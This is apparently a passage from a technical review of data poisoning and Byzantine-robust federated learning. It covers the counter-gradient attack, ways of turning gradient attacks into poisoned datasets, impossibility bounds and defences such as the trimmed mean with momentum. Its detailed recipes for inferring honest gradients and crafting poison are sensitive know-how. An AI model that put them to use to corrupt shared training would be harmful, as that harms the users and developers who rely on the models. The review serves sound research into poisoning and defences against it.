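| Two-layer network, summed | 79% | 79% | 79% |

Without the label noise the difference was smaller, and the averaged version might have caught up with longer training. The experiment makes a fair case for sums when everyone is honest. But sums give more weight to whoever supplies the most data, and in an open system that could be the attacker. Hoang co-authored the 2022 theorem, but *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) recommends averaging the loss within each source and then combining the sources' gradients robustly, so that security depends on the share of bad sources and not on the volume of bad data.

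### One enormous point or many smaller ones

By Theorem 5, a single data point is enough for the attack in linear regression under squared ℓ2. Neither a cap on the number of points nor averaging stops it, because one point is within any cap and its average equals its sum. Local PAC* learning is therefore sufficient but not necessary for converting a gradient attack into data poisoning.

However, this data point is conspicuous. Its query, the sum of the honest gradients at the target, grows in proportion to the number of users, n. The attacker's local model φ also has to move a distance proportional to n, so the answer, roughly the product of the two, grows with n². Farhadkhani and colleagues acknowledge that basic outlier detection could flag such a point, but add that about n² points with queries of ordinary length would have the same effect.

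In the example with ten honest users, the attacker's single point was the query 20 with the answer 221. Dividing both by 20 gives the query 1 with the answer 11.05, and 400 copies of that point have the same effect. The queries now look normal, but the answers don't, because the honest users would all answer 0. Spreading the attack over more points can't make the answers look normal, since φ is 11. Checking the answers could therefore expose the attack, at least where honest users broadly agree.

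The attacker needs fewer than n² points if the answers can be a little more extreme. Twenty copies of the query 1 with the answer 12 also work, as does a single copy with the answer 31. To block the attack, the server has to limit the answers as well as the queries and the number of points.

### Classification needs a minimum dose

A classifier's labels come from a fixed list, so a poisoner can't make them larger. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, worked out how this limits the attacker in centralised training, where one model learns from everybody's examples at equal weight. They call a target model reachable if some set of poisoned examples cancels the gradient of the clean data at that target. In least-squares regression, an attacker who can choose the inputs and answers freely can reach any target with any share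 of poison above zero.

Let w be the target parameters of a logistic regression model, and let c be the dot product of w with the average gradient of the clean data at w. If c is positive, the attacker needs at least c/0.28 poisoned examples for every clean one. This is because the clean data pull the parameters back towards zero, and the poisoned data must supply an equal pull outwards. Each poisoned example contributes at most about 0.28 to that outward pull, wherever the attacker places it. An example close to the decision boundary has little leverage in the direction of w, and one far out on the correct side has a gradient close to zero because the target model already classifies it confidently.

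Hoang states that one point is also enough in logistic regression, but the formula given as proof doesn't produce the required gradient, and Lu and colleagues' limit rules the claim out. The limit is compatible with the 2022 theorem because the theorem allows the attacker to add as much data as needed.

Lu and colleagues tested the threshold on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They chose a target model that cut a logistic classifier's accuracy from 92% to 21%. Their two-class formula gave a threshold of 1.15 poisoned images for every clean one. With ten classes, they could prove only that about a quarter of that amount was necessary. Yet their attack lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points with poison equal to 3% of the clean data, and by 64 points with 10%. So an attacker needs far less poison to make a model bad than to produce a particular bad model. When Lu and colleagues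 clipped the poisoned images to the range of the clean ones, the 64-point drop shrank to 27 points.

### Learning what the honest users contribute

The theorem is only about whether a suitable dataset exists. To find it, the attacker needs to know the sum of the honest reports at the target, and if they guess wrong, the global model misses the target. In the one-parameter example, if the attacker prepares for ten honest users and there are twenty, the global model ends up at 0.52 instead of 1.

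In federated learning, participants can work out this information because the server sends them the global model in every round. A participant can see how far the model moved, divide by the learning rate and subtract their own report to get the sum of everyone else's reports. Farhadkhani and colleagues based the counter-gradient attack on this calculation. The attacker assumes that the others will report the same sum again, then sends the plausible vector that would bring the model closest to the target τ.

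Under squared ℓ2 every vector is plausible, so the attacker can always cancel the estimated sum and cover the remaining distance in one step. The result is

new ρ = τ − γ × (honest sum this round − honest sum last round)

The model misses the target only by as much as the honest reports have changed since the last round. In the one-parameter example, with a learning rate of 0.01, the model goes from 0 to 1, then 0.8, 1.04, 0.95 and 1.02. By Theorem 4 in the paper, the attack converges to the target if the losses are convex and smooth, honest users refit their local models fully in each round, and γ is small enough. The attacker needs to know only the learning rates, the successive global models and the target.

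Once the attack has converged, the attacker can compute φ from its final vector, using the formula from the previous section, and then use φ to label a poisoned dataset. This is practical for someone who can watch a training run before submitting data. Someone who uploads data to a central server doesn't see the broadcasts made during training, and would have to estimate the honest data in some other way.

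### The experiment on handwritten digits

Farhadkhani and colleagues tested the whole procedure on MNIST with a linear classifier. Ten honest users held 6,000 images each. The attacker's target was a model that labels every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2 and so on, with 9s labelled as 0s. The counter-gradient attack failed under ℓ2. Under squared ℓ2, it brought the global model to the target, even though honest users took only one gradient step per round instead of refitting fully.

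They then converted the successful attack into data. Random images labelled by φ would have worked eventually, but to get more informative ones, they shifted random images to where φ considers all ten labels equally likely and added a little noise. Training on these images teaches the learner exactly where the boundaries between the classes should run. With 2,000 of them, or one for every thirty honest images (3.3%), the attacker relabelled all ten digits.

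The low figure depends on several favourable choices:

- Many of the poisoned images had pixel values outside the valid range, so a simple check would have rejected them.
- Each image carried a full set of ten probabilities instead of one label. Someone who can attach only one label at a time would have to submit each image many times to convey the same information.
- Training started close to the expected answer, because convergence was slow. The run confirms that the poisoned model is the minimum, but it doesn't show how long ordinary training would take to get there.

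A further experiment in the paper's appendix kept the pixels within the valid range by rescaling the images and setting negative values to zero. It needed about 100,000 images, fifty times as many as before, even though there were two honest users instead of ten. By the appendix's estimate, the amount of poison must grow in proportion to the number of other users, so an attack against ten would probably have needed several times more images. Valid pixel values don't make an image look like a digit, so a person checking the data might still notice. If the server could verify that every label was correct, the recipe would fail completely, since it relies on φ's wrong answers.

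Honest data have less influence on the shared model in the personalised system than in pooled training, which explains why the 3.3% also appears to conflict with Lu and colleagues' threshold. In pooled training, every honest image contributes directly to the shared model's gradient. In the personalised system, an honest user affects the global model only through the regulariser, which pulls it towards the user's local model with a force of 2λ times the distance between the two. Once 6,000 images have determined the local model, another 6,000 would add almost nothing to that force. The attacker therefore had to outweigh ten users, each fairly weakly tied to the global model, rather than 60,000 images. As λ grows, the system approaches pooled training and the attacker loses this advantage.

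### Neural networks beyond the last layer

The theorem doesn't cover whole neural networks because their losses aren't convex and because different lists of parameters can compute the same function. Farhadkhani and colleagues suggest that one could define a user's preferred model by what it computes instead of by its parameters. That change alone wouldn't make the proof work, because the regulariser compares lists of parameters, so two local models that compute the same function can still pull the global model in different directions.

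The theory does apply to the last layer, which is an ordinary linear classifier if the earlier layers stay fixed. Those earlier layers turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it. Farhadkhani and colleagues took a network already trained on CIFAR-10, the dataset of small photographs, and tested one attacker against ten other users. The counter-gradient attack again shifted every label by one, and they converted the attack into poisoned data in the same way as before.

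However, this poison consisted of embeddings, whereas a real contributor submits images. Farhadkhani and colleagues concede that the experiment "does not quite correspond to data poisoning". An attacker would still have to find an image that the earlier layers convert into the required embedding. Other researchers have done this for some networks, but nothing guarantees that such an image exists. The experiment therefore supports only the step from gradients to embeddings.

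### Does the theorem cover a defended server?

Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, object that the 2022 theorem "considers only the classic non-robust distributed SGD algorithm" (stochastic gradient descent). That algorithm uses plain averaging, which has no guarantee against corrupted workers, so in their view an equivalence proved for it does not establish one for systems that use robust aggregation.

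The server only adds up reports, but the regulariser can provide robustness of its own. ℓ2 caps each user's pull and so puts the global model at the geometric median of the local models. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) uses the same median as a defence and describes it as a centre based on majority vote, although there the server applies it to batches of gradients. The 2022 proof covers at least the smooth version of ℓ2, so the theorem isn't limited to undefended systems. It shows that the cap from that regulariser restrains both attackers to the same extent.

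How much protection that gives depends on whether honest users agree. The counter-gradient attack fails under ℓ2, which is encouraging, but it is only one attack, and Farhadkhani and colleagues say it isn't the best one available. Suppose five honest users have local models firmly at −1 and five at 1. Between those points their pulls cancel, so an eleventh user can put the global model anywhere in that range, with either false gradients or poisoned data. In the earlier example, where all ten were at 0, the same user couldn't move it.

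The objection holds for a server that trains one shared model and filters gradients with a trimmed mean or Krum. The setting that Boudou and colleagues study also violates a second condition, because each poisoner has a fixed-size dataset and can't keep adding examples until φ takes effect.

Poisoning can still defeat some robust rules, as Hoang showed for linear regression. In that analysis, each example counts as a separate worker, and the server takes the geometric median of the examples' gradients. The poisoners draw random inputs from the same distribution as the honest ones and label them with the target model. The target model fits these examples perfectly, so their gradients at the target are zero. The geometric median there is also zero unless the honest gradients, each scaled to length one, sum to a vector whose length exceeds the number of poisoned examples.

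When the model has many parameters, the honest gradients point in almost unrelated directions and largely cancel. Hoang proved that, with high probability, P poisoned examples among H honest ones are enough to keep training at the target once it gets there, provided the model has at least 169H²/P² parameters. With one poisoned example per hundred honest ones, that is about 1.7 million parameters. The proof assumes that honest inputs favour no direction and that honest examples far outnumber parameters. It does not show that training would reach the target.

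## Limits that no learning algorithm can escape

The 2022 theorem does not cover servers that filter gradients with a trimmed mean or Krum, but two corollaries in the same paper limit how well any learning algorithm, defended or not, can resist poisoning when honest users disagree. Other researchers had already proved such limits for gradient attacks. Farhadkhani and colleagues reason that if poisoners can achieve whatever a converging gradient attack can, those limits also apply to poisoning, but the corollaries rest on a simpler argument.

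### What counts as resisting poisoners

Suppose that F of N users are poisoners. The system aims for the average of the honest users' preferred models, which is what squared ℓ2 regularisation would learn from the honest users alone, given enough data. An algorithm achieves (F, N, C)-Byzantine learning if it has this property:

For any group of N − F honest users, any preferred models, and any ε and δ above zero, there is a number k such that, if each honest user answers k queries with their preferred model, then with probability at least 1 − δ the global model ρ satisfies

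‖ρ − honest average‖² ≤ C² × (largest distance between two honest users' preferred models)² + ε

whatever data the F poisoners submit.

C is therefore the error that poisoners can cause, as a fraction of the largest disagreement between honest users. If the honest users all agree, the algorithm must find their common model, however large C is. Under this definition, honest users can supply as much data as the algorithm needs, so sampling noise doesn't contribute to the error. But poisoners can also see everyone else's data before choosing their own.

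No algorithm can achieve this for any C if F is at least N/2 (Corollary 1), or with C below F/(N − F) for smaller F (Corollary 2). The second lower bound is about 1% of the largest disagreement among honest users when one user in a hundred is a poisoner, and two-thirds of it when forty are.

### The same data with different people honest

Both corollaries extend the argument used to show that every robust rule has a minimum κ, which is that the same reports can come from different sets of honest users. Suppose there are ten users, up to two of whom are poisoners, and the model is a single number. Eight users submit data labelled by the model 0, and the other two submit data labelled by the model 1.

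Suppose an algorithm guarantees that its output differs from the honest users' average by at most C times the largest disagreement between honest users. Eight of ten users report 0 and two report 1, and two of the ten are poisoners. If the poisoners are the two who report 1, the honest users all agree, so the algorithm must output 0. If the poisoners are among the eight who report 0, the honest average is 2/8 = 0.25, but the data are the same, so the algorithm still outputs 0 and misses by 0.25. The largest honest disagreement in this case is 1, so C must be at least 0.25, which is F/(N − F) with N = 10 users and F = 2 poisoners.

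The proof in the paper's Appendix D uses this argument with general F and N. Honest data are random, so the proof must show that both guarantees can hold for the same datasets. With δ = 1/3, each guarantee fails with probability at most 1/3, so both hold together with probability at least 1/3. One line has ε where √ε belongs, but the result stands because both shrink to zero in the last step.

For Corollary 1, suppose that five users prefer −1, five prefer 1, and five of the ten are poisoners. Either group could be the honest one, and each is unanimous, so the algorithm would have to output both −1 and 1. Raising C doesn't help, because C only multiplies the disagreement among honest users, which is zero. Moving the two groups' preferences further apart can make the error arbitrarily large.

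In the first example, an algorithm could answer 0.125, halfway between the two correct answers. This breaks the guarantee for unanimous honest users but halves the worst error. No answer has a smaller worst error, because the correct answers are 0.25 apart. El-Mhamdi and colleagues use this version of the limit in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*. If every user's vector lies within distance Δ of the origin, then for some set of vectors any estimate of the honest mean could be wrong by at least FΔ/(N − F).

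Estimating the median instead of the average would solve the problem in the first example, where the honest median is 0 in both cases. It wouldn't help if five users preferred 0 and five preferred 1. If two users in one group were poisoners, the other group would have an honest majority of five to three, but the server couldn't tell which group that was.

### Do the corollaries need the equivalence?

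The poisoners in these examples only label queries with a model they pretend to prefer. This is already data poisoning, so there is no gradient attack to convert, and Appendix D never uses Theorem 1. The corollaries therefore don't need the theorem's convex losses, regularisers or converging gradients. The argument also applies to neural networks, although distances between parameter vectors are less meaningful there.

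The two earlier results that the paper cites work similarly. In *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020) studied machines that train together without a trusted server. They proved a different equivalence, between learning and a task they call averaging agreement. Each machine starts with a vector, and the honest machines must end up with nearly the same vector, close to the average of their starting ones. Any algorithm that can learn can also average, because if machine j has the loss ‖θ − xⱼ‖², where xⱼ is its starting vector, the average loss is lowest at the mean of the starting vectors. Any limit on averaging is therefore a limit on learning.

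A footnote in the *Jungle* paper gives the constant in Corollary 2. When messages arrive on time, no algorithm can achieve an error below f/h of the largest disagreement between honest machines, where h is the number of honest machines. When messages can be delayed indefinitely, this lower bound can double to 2f/h. A machine can't wait for more than h messages, because the f corrupted machines may never send any, so it may proceed without hearing from f honest ones. With two corrupted machines out of ten, the bound rises from 0.25 to 0.5 of the largest disagreement.

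*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) compares two situations in which a learning algorithm receives the same gradients. In the first, a fraction δ of the workers are honest but have unusual loss functions. In the second, those workers are attackers who imitate having the same functions. With two such workers out of ten, the correct answer is 0.2 in the first situation and 0 in the second, so every algorithm misses one of them by at least 0.1, however long it trains. In general, the squared length of the honest gradient can't be guaranteed to fall below δζ²/4, where ζ² bounds the variance of the honest gradients. The loss functions in the proof are squared distances from a point, so ordinary data can produce them.

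In 2024, Farhadkhani and colleagues proved a lower bound directly for data poisoning, without using the 2022 theorem. Their proof again relies on two runs that the learning algorithm cannot tell apart, and every worker's data consist of copies of one of two values. An impossibility result would need a conversion theorem only if its attackers sent something that an honest worker with unusual data never would.

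### Minorities that look like attackers

Honest users can disagree about which comments are abusive. Suppose a platform trains a content moderation filter on users' reports. A small community may sincerely find a phrase abusive when most people don't, and a group of fake accounts could submit the same reports to silence an opponent. Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that where there is no clear ground truth, a strategic user can always claim that their data are honest. They add that discarding such data as outliers may be unethical, because it amounts to rejecting a minority's viewpoint.

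Under this definition, any algorithm that resists two poisoners among ten users must ignore any two who dissent when the other eight agree. In the example with eight users at 0 and two at 1, it must output 0, whatever its C, even if all ten users are honest and the true average is 0.2. The *Jungle* paper warns that filtering outliers "may discard minorities with vastly diverging views".

The corollaries limit only the global model, so personalisation can still give dissenters who supply enough data the local model they prefer. It doesn't help when one decision applies to everyone, such as whether a platform deletes a comment.

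Karimireddy and colleagues showed that robust aggregation rules can fail to learn from minority data even when nobody attacks. They divided handwritten digits among 20 workers so that different workers held different digits, with each successive digit rarer than the last. Models trained with Krum or either of two kinds of median learned little beyond the two or three most common digits. In a second experiment, with equally common digits, five of 25 workers carried out a "mimic" attack by copying the reports of one honest worker. No filter can distinguish the copies from the original, and the repetition makes that worker's data seem more typical than they are. An attacker who obtained the worker's dataset could do much the same by data poisoning.

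As a remedy, they proposed bucketing. The server randomly assigns workers to buckets, averages the reports within each bucket, and applies the robust rule to the averages, which differ less than the individual reports do. But one attacker contaminates a whole bucket, so with buckets of two the corrupted share can double. The table shows test accuracy when workers held different digits.

| Rule | No attack | No attack, buckets of two | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, buckets of two |
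|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99% | 99% | 93% | 93% |
| Krum | 90% | 93% | 37% | 53% |
| Coordinate-by-coordinate median | 80% | 96% | 64% | 79% |
| Geometric median | 83% | 97% | 79% | 91% |
| Centred clipping | 99% | 99% | 92% | 93% |

Centred clipping starts from a guess at the average and caps how far each report can move the estimate from that guess. It did well even without buckets, but someone has to choose the cap, and the right value depends on how much honest workers' reports differ.

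Most of this damage was avoidable, unlike the error in Corollary 2. The workers held different digits, but their labels were consistent, and one network could classify all the digits. In the corollaries, honest users want different answers to the same queries.

### When one model suits everyone

If all honest users prefer the same model, Corollary 2 allows an error of zero. When honest data are homogeneous, robust aggregation with a trusted server achieves this in the long run. The *Jungle* paper proves that machines without a trusted server can also achieve it if few enough of them are corrupted.

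Workers' data don't have to be identical for this to work. Karimireddy and colleagues replace the fixed bound on the variance of honest gradients with one that shrinks as training progresses:

variance of honest gradients ≤ B² × (length of their average)²

When the average gradient reaches zero, every honest worker's gradient must be zero too, so one model fits all the honest data. This is plausible for a network with enough parameters to fit every training example. If B² is small enough relative to the share of attackers, training with a suitable robust rule then converges to a point where the honest gradient is zero. Honest reports grow more alike as training goes on, so a false report has to be closer to them to avoid detection. The guarantee covers only the honest workers' training data, and a model can fit that data perfectly and still give the attacker's answers on other inputs.

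Users also need enough data for their gradients to reflect what they have in common. El-Mhamdi and colleagues estimate the typical error in a user's gradient as σ√(d/m), where m is the number of examples, d is the number of parameters and σ is the size of the noise in each coordinate. A phone user supplies far fewer examples than a large model has parameters, so users whose gradients would be similar with enough data may send the server very different ones.

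### The "impossible safety" argument

*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* uses these limits to argue that large models cannot be both highly accurate and secure. Developers want far more text than trusted sources contain. English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words, whereas a billion people typing 300 words a day would produce about 10¹⁵ words in a decade. Some of that text would come from fake accounts, and real users would complete a phrase such as "vaccines are" in different ways. Training repeatedly averages gradients from such data, so El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that securing it is unlikely to be easier than estimating the mean of honest reports when false ones are mixed in. They make a similar argument about privacy. They call for a moratorium on rushed deployment and want regulators to presume that large models break the law until developers show otherwise.

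The limit on averaging is sound, but it is weaker than its illustration suggests. In that example, one user in a thousand is malicious, the model has 10¹² parameters, and the squared error can't be brought below 10⁶. This figure assumes that users' vectors can be as long as √d, where d is the number of parameters, which gives a length of a million. A squared error of 10⁶ means an error of 1,000, or a thousandth of that length, in line with the attackers' share of the users. The theorem therefore shows that attackers can't be prevented from having influence roughly in proportion to their numbers. It doesn't show that a tiny group can take over a large model. However, a small group could still supply most of the relevant data on a subject that few honest people write about.

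The theorem also covers only the worst case. It shows that some set of users defeats any algorithm, but not that the users behind a particular language model are such a set. El-Mhamdi and colleagues count the capacity to memorise training data among the dangers of large models, but the same capacity allows Karimireddy and colleagues to avoid the limit. Memorisation can't reconcile people who want different completions of the same sentence, however, so the impossibility argument is strongest for opinions and recommendations. It is weaker for image labelling because, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues note, people usually label images alike.

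In other respects they think that the standard model of attack is too optimistic. Honest users also write hate speech and repeat misinformation, so even a perfect estimate of the honest average might not be worth learning. Generative AI makes fake accounts cheaper to run, and if they outnumber real users, Corollary 1 rules out any guarantee. They propose, among other things, certifying the people who supply data, ideally with a single verifiable identifier per person. This would reduce F, since one person could no longer pose as thousands, but it wouldn't reveal which of the remaining users were lying about their preferences.

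## Why both attacks force the same optimisation error

In their 2024 paper, Farhadkhani and colleagues concluded that defending against arbitrary false gradients isn't "an overkill", at least for the training loss, even if realistic attackers can corrupt only data. In the worst case, f workers with poisoned data cause a permanent error of order (f/n) × ζ²/μ, where ζ² measures heterogeneity and μ measures how steeply the loss rises. An existing defence keeps the error to the same order even if those f workers send arbitrary vectors. Unlike the 2022 theorem, this result covers servers that use robust aggregation.

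### Four numbers that describe a training problem

The bounds on the optimisation error (the honest workers' excess loss over the best achievable) depend on four numbers:

- L measures smoothness. When the parameters move a distance r, each worker's gradient changes by at most L × r.
- μ comes from the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. The squared length of the honest gradient is always at least 2μ times the excess loss.
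- σ² limits the noise. It is the largest average squared distance between the gradient on one random example and the worker's full gradient.
- ζ², as before, bounds the variance of the honest workers' full gradients at every θ.

The PL condition rules out points where the gradient is zero other than global minima, so gradient descent can't get stuck. Strongly convex losses satisfy it, and so do some non-convex ones, such as θ² + 3 sin²θ, whose graph has ripples but is flat only at θ = 0. A neural network's loss does not satisfy it if it has a local minimum that isn't global.

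The condition number is K = L/μ. For a quadratic loss, it is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. Gradient descent is slow when K is large, because a step size small enough to remain stable in the direction of largest curvature makes little progress in the direction of smallest curvature.

### The error that poisoned data can force

The lower bound applies the previous section's argument about indistinguishable situations to a problem with one parameter. Each example is a number x with loss (μ/2)(θ − x)², so the best model is the average of the honest data. All but f of the workers hold only the value 0, and the other f hold only some value a. The server cannot tell whether those f workers are poisoned or honest, so it can do no better than aim halfway between the correct answers for the two cases.

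A larger a moves the correct answers further apart. But if the unusual workers are honest, the variance of the honest gradients must not exceed ζ², and this limits a. The rarer the unusual value is, the further out it can lie within that limit. Choosing the largest permitted a gives a worst-case error of at least

(ζ²/8μ) × f/(n − 2f)

The 2024 paper's proof has a slightly larger constant because its loss satisfies the PL condition only with μ/2 in place of μ, but this doesn't change the order of the bound.

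With 100 workers, ten poisoners can force an error of 0.0156 × ζ²/μ and one poisoner can force 0.0013 × ζ²/μ, about a twelfth as much. The error from one poisoner would be about a hundredth of the error from ten if the single poisoner had to stay as close to the honest data as the ten do.

### A defence that also withstands false gradients

The defence combines a trimmed mean at the server with momentum, a running average of past gradients, at the workers. In each round, an honest worker draws one example, computes its gradient g and updates its momentum m:

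new m = β × old m + (1 − β) × g

The worker sends m to the server instead of g, while corrupted workers can send anything. The server then subtracts γ times the trimmed mean of the n vectors from θ.

Momentum makes honest reports more alike, because noise changes from round to round and largely cancels in a running average. Heterogeneity persists. With β fixed, the proof shows that the variance of the honest workers' momentum settles at no more than

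ζ² + (1 − β)σ²

With β = 0.99, a false report can exploit only a hundredth of the σ² that it could exploit without momentum.

The learning rate γ stays constant for the first half of a long run and then falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t counts the rounds since halfway. The momentum coefficient β is set so that 1 − β is 18L times the previous round's learning rate. After the first round, there is therefore no momentum until halfway, and then it gradually increases. With K = 10 and 100,000 rounds, β ends at about 0.98. Large steps bring the model close to the minimum quickly early on, when noise matters little, and smaller steps and longer averages remove the noise later.

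The changing β makes the proof harder, since the variance of the momentum no longer has one fixed limit. Farhadkhani and colleagues therefore track three quantities at once: the excess loss, the squared distance between the honest workers' average momentum and the true gradient, and the variance of their momentum. A weighted sum of the three, V, satisfies

new V ≤ (1 − μγ/3) × V + 27L(κ + 1/(n − f))σ²γ² + (3/2)κζ²γ

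Here κ is the robustness coefficient from Allouah and colleagues' definition, which for the trimmed mean is 6f/(n − 2f) × (1 + f/(n − 2f)). The first term on the right shrinks V in every round by an amount proportional to γ. The noise term has a factor of γ², so it becomes negligible compared with the shrinkage as γ falls. The heterogeneity term has a factor of γ, like the shrinkage, and the two balance when V equals 9κζ²/(2μ). The excess loss can't exceed V, so this is also the limit on the permanent error. When few workers are corrupt, κ is about 6f/n, and the limit has the same order as the lower bound.

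Two errors of the same order can still differ greatly in size. With ten corrupted workers out of 100, this guarantee is 3.8 × ζ²/μ, about 240 times the error that poisoners can provably force. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) narrows the gap considerably by treating the server's output as a gradient with a limited error and applying standard results about gradient descent with such errors. For strongly convex losses, exact gradients and a rule related to centred clipping, its guarantee in the same example is 0.29 × ζ²/μ, about 18 times that error. False gradients might still do several times more harm than poisoned data, but not arbitrarily more.

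This result requires momentum when gradients are noisy. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, proved that without momentum, some rules that meet the robustness definition leave a further error of order κσ²/μ no matter how long training lasts. They also trained a small network on handwritten digits with 17 honest workers. When the workers had similar data but computed each gradient on a single image, robust rules without momentum did much worse than plain averaging, and adding momentum roughly closed the gap. When the workers had very different data and used larger mini-batches, a gap remained with or without momentum.

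### How many rounds training needs

The two attacks can also be compared by how much they slow training down. Let Q₀ be the excess loss at the start. To get within ε of the permanent error, any algorithm that faces f poisoners needs a number of rounds of order at least

((1 + f)/n) × σ²/(με) + K × log(Q₀/ε)

The trimmed mean with momentum achieves this against Byzantine workers, except that its first term is K times larger.

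The f in the first term comes from another pair of situations that the server can't tell apart. In one, every honest example is 0, but f poisoners can pretend to have drawn very large values. In the other, some honest examples really are very large, but so rare that the number of workers who ever draw one is comparable to f. The longer training lasts, the rarer these examples must be, so the resulting error shrinks gradually.

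Without attackers, 100 workers reduce the noise term a hundredfold compared with one worker. With ten poisoners among them, the factor is 11/100, so the reduction is only ninefold. If a tenth of the workers are corrupt however many there are, adding workers can never reduce the noise term more than about tenfold.

When K = 100, the extra factor of K allows for a hundred times as many rounds, which could matter a great deal in practice. The poisoning bound lacks this factor because its noise term comes from a problem with K = 1. Farhadkhani and colleagues conjecture that the factor is unavoidable for PL losses in general, and note that the best known bound for training without attackers also has it. If the conjecture is correct, neither attack causes the extra factor.

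Part of the answer was already available for a simpler setting. Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li (2018), in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*, studied honest workers who all draw examples from the same distribution. Their server keeps a running average of each worker's gradients. Honest averages move closer together as noise cancels, so the server permanently ignores any worker whose average strays too far. It also checks how each worker's gradients line up with the model's movement since the start. For strongly convex losses, the number of rounds is, up to logarithms, of order

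K + (1/n + (f/n)²) × σ²/(με)

This noise term does not depend on K and matches the 2018 paper's lower bound. The attackers in that bound only draw examples from the wrong distribution, so the paper had in effect already shown that poisoning can slow training as much as false gradients do.

The corrupted share is squared here. With ten corrupted workers out of 100, the factor in front of σ²/(με) is 0.02, compared with 0.11 in the 2024 lower bound. The two results are compatible because Alistarh and colleagues assume that every honest gradient is within σ of the true one. This excludes the rare, very large examples behind the 2024 bound, which requires only that the variance be bounded.

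Farhadkhani and colleagues object that the 2018 upper bound needs this limit on the noise, while the lower bound uses Gaussian noise, which has no limit. They are right, but the mismatch matters little because, as Alistarh and colleagues point out, Gaussian noise almost never exceeds a threshold that grows only with the square root of a logarithm. A more serious restriction is that honest workers' data must come from one distribution. Otherwise the server could permanently exclude an honest hospital because its patients are unusual.

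Later work hasn't settled the role of K when honest data differ:

- Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, reduced the noise-free term from K to √K for strongly convex losses by using acceleration, which exploits the direction of earlier steps. Their upper and lower bounds still differ by powers of K elsewhere, perhaps partly because they measure the error by the length of the gradient.
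- *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026) gives a bound for PL losses whose noise term still has the extra factor of K.
- Ruan and colleagues call their bounds tight, but this refers to the permanent error. Their formulas for the speed of training leave out some of the dependence on L and μ.

### When no fixed limit on heterogeneity exists

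The fourth assumption is the hardest to defend. Two honest workers can have the losses ½θ² and (3/2)θ², for example in least-squares regression when one worker's queries are larger. Both losses are minimised at θ = 0, but their gradients are θ and 3θ. The variance of these gradients is θ², so no single ζ² bounds it for every θ.

Recent papers therefore add a constant to the shrinking limit that Karimireddy and colleagues used:

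variance of honest gradients ≤ G² + B² × (length of their average)²

G² is the variance allowed at the minimum. The two workers above satisfy the condition with G = 0 and B² = 1/4.

Gaucher and colleagues restate a lower bound that Allouah and others proved under this condition:

(G²/8μ) × f/(n − (2 + B²)f)

With B = 0, this is the poisoning bound above. The error grows with B, and no guarantee is possible once the corrupted share exceeds 1/(2 + B²). For B² = 1, the limit is a third of the workers instead of half. The losses in this bound are quadratics, which regression data can produce, so the bound should apply to poisoners as well as gradient attackers.

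Gaucher and colleagues' defence achieves the same order of error, but only when a smaller share of workers is corrupt. With B² = 1 and the rule related to centred clipping, this guarantee holds for shares below an eighth. The two attacks therefore still have the same worst case under the looser condition when few workers are corrupt. For shares between an eighth and a third, these results do not show whether false gradients are worse than poisoned data.

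### Poisoned workers and scattered poisoned examples

Farhadkhani and colleagues' second result covers bad examples on otherwise honest workers. As before, up to f workers may have wholly poisoned data. In addition, an attacker can corrupt b of the m examples on every other worker. The best achievable error is then of order

(f/n) × ζ²/μ + (b/m) × σ²/μ

where σ² is now the variance of the gradients of a worker's clean examples.

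The lower bound for the second term comes from applying the earlier argument to a single dataset, where b unusual examples may be either poisoned or genuine. If every worker has a copy of this dataset, consulting more workers doesn't help determine which.

The defence achieves this error by trimming twice. Each honest worker computes a separate gradient for every example and takes their trimmed mean, discarding the b largest and b smallest values in each coordinate. The server then takes the trimmed mean of the workers' results. Trimming on each worker protects against bad examples spread across all the workers, where trimming at the server alone guarantees nothing. But it takes a lot of computation, because every worker has to compute and sort m gradients in every round. The guarantee holds even if the f wholly corrupted workers send arbitrary vectors.

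A small example shows how the location of the bad data matters. Ten workers hold ten numbers each, and the loss is ½(θ − x)². Five workers have numbers centred on 0, and the other five have numbers centred on 10. On each worker, five numbers are 1 below the centre and five are 1 above it. The attacker may corrupt ten of the 100 numbers.

Suppose first that the attacker takes over one of the workers centred on 0 and replaces its data with numbers centred on 10. The nine honest workers' average is 5.56. The server receives four averages of 0 and six of 10, drops one of each, and averages the rest to get 6.25. The error of 0.69 gives an excess loss of 0.241.

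Suppose instead the attacker replaces one low number on every worker with a very high one. Each worker's clean numbers average 0.11 above its centre. Trimming removes the false number and one genuine low number, leaving an average 0.25 above the centre. Every worker's average is therefore 0.14 too high, and so is the server's. The excess loss is 0.010.

| Honest workers' centres | One worker wholly poisoned | One number in ten poisoned on every worker |
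|---|---|---|
| Half at 0, half at 10 | 0.241 | 0.010 |
| All at 5 | 0 | 0.010 |

In the first row, concentrating the bad data does 25 times as much harm, because the workers' centres have 25 times the variance of the numbers around each centre. In the second row, the honest workers agree, so the server recovers their average exactly and only the scattered attack has any effect.

Farhadkhani and colleagues conclude that wholly poisoned workers are the stronger threat when workers' data differ. Their formula supports this only if ζ² is larger than σ². On phones, for instance, one user's messages may vary more than the averages of different users, so scattered corruption could be worse.

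Setting n = 1 and f = 0 gives ordinary central training on one dataset with b bad examples. The heterogeneity term disappears, and the best achievable error is of order (b/m) × σ²/μ.

### Is a Byzantine defence overkill?

For the worst-case training loss, the 2024 result answers the objection well. Even if attackers can only poison data, no defence can guarantee a permanent error of a lower order than the trimmed mean with momentum already guarantees against false gradients. A specialised defence could still improve the constant, or the speed if K is large.

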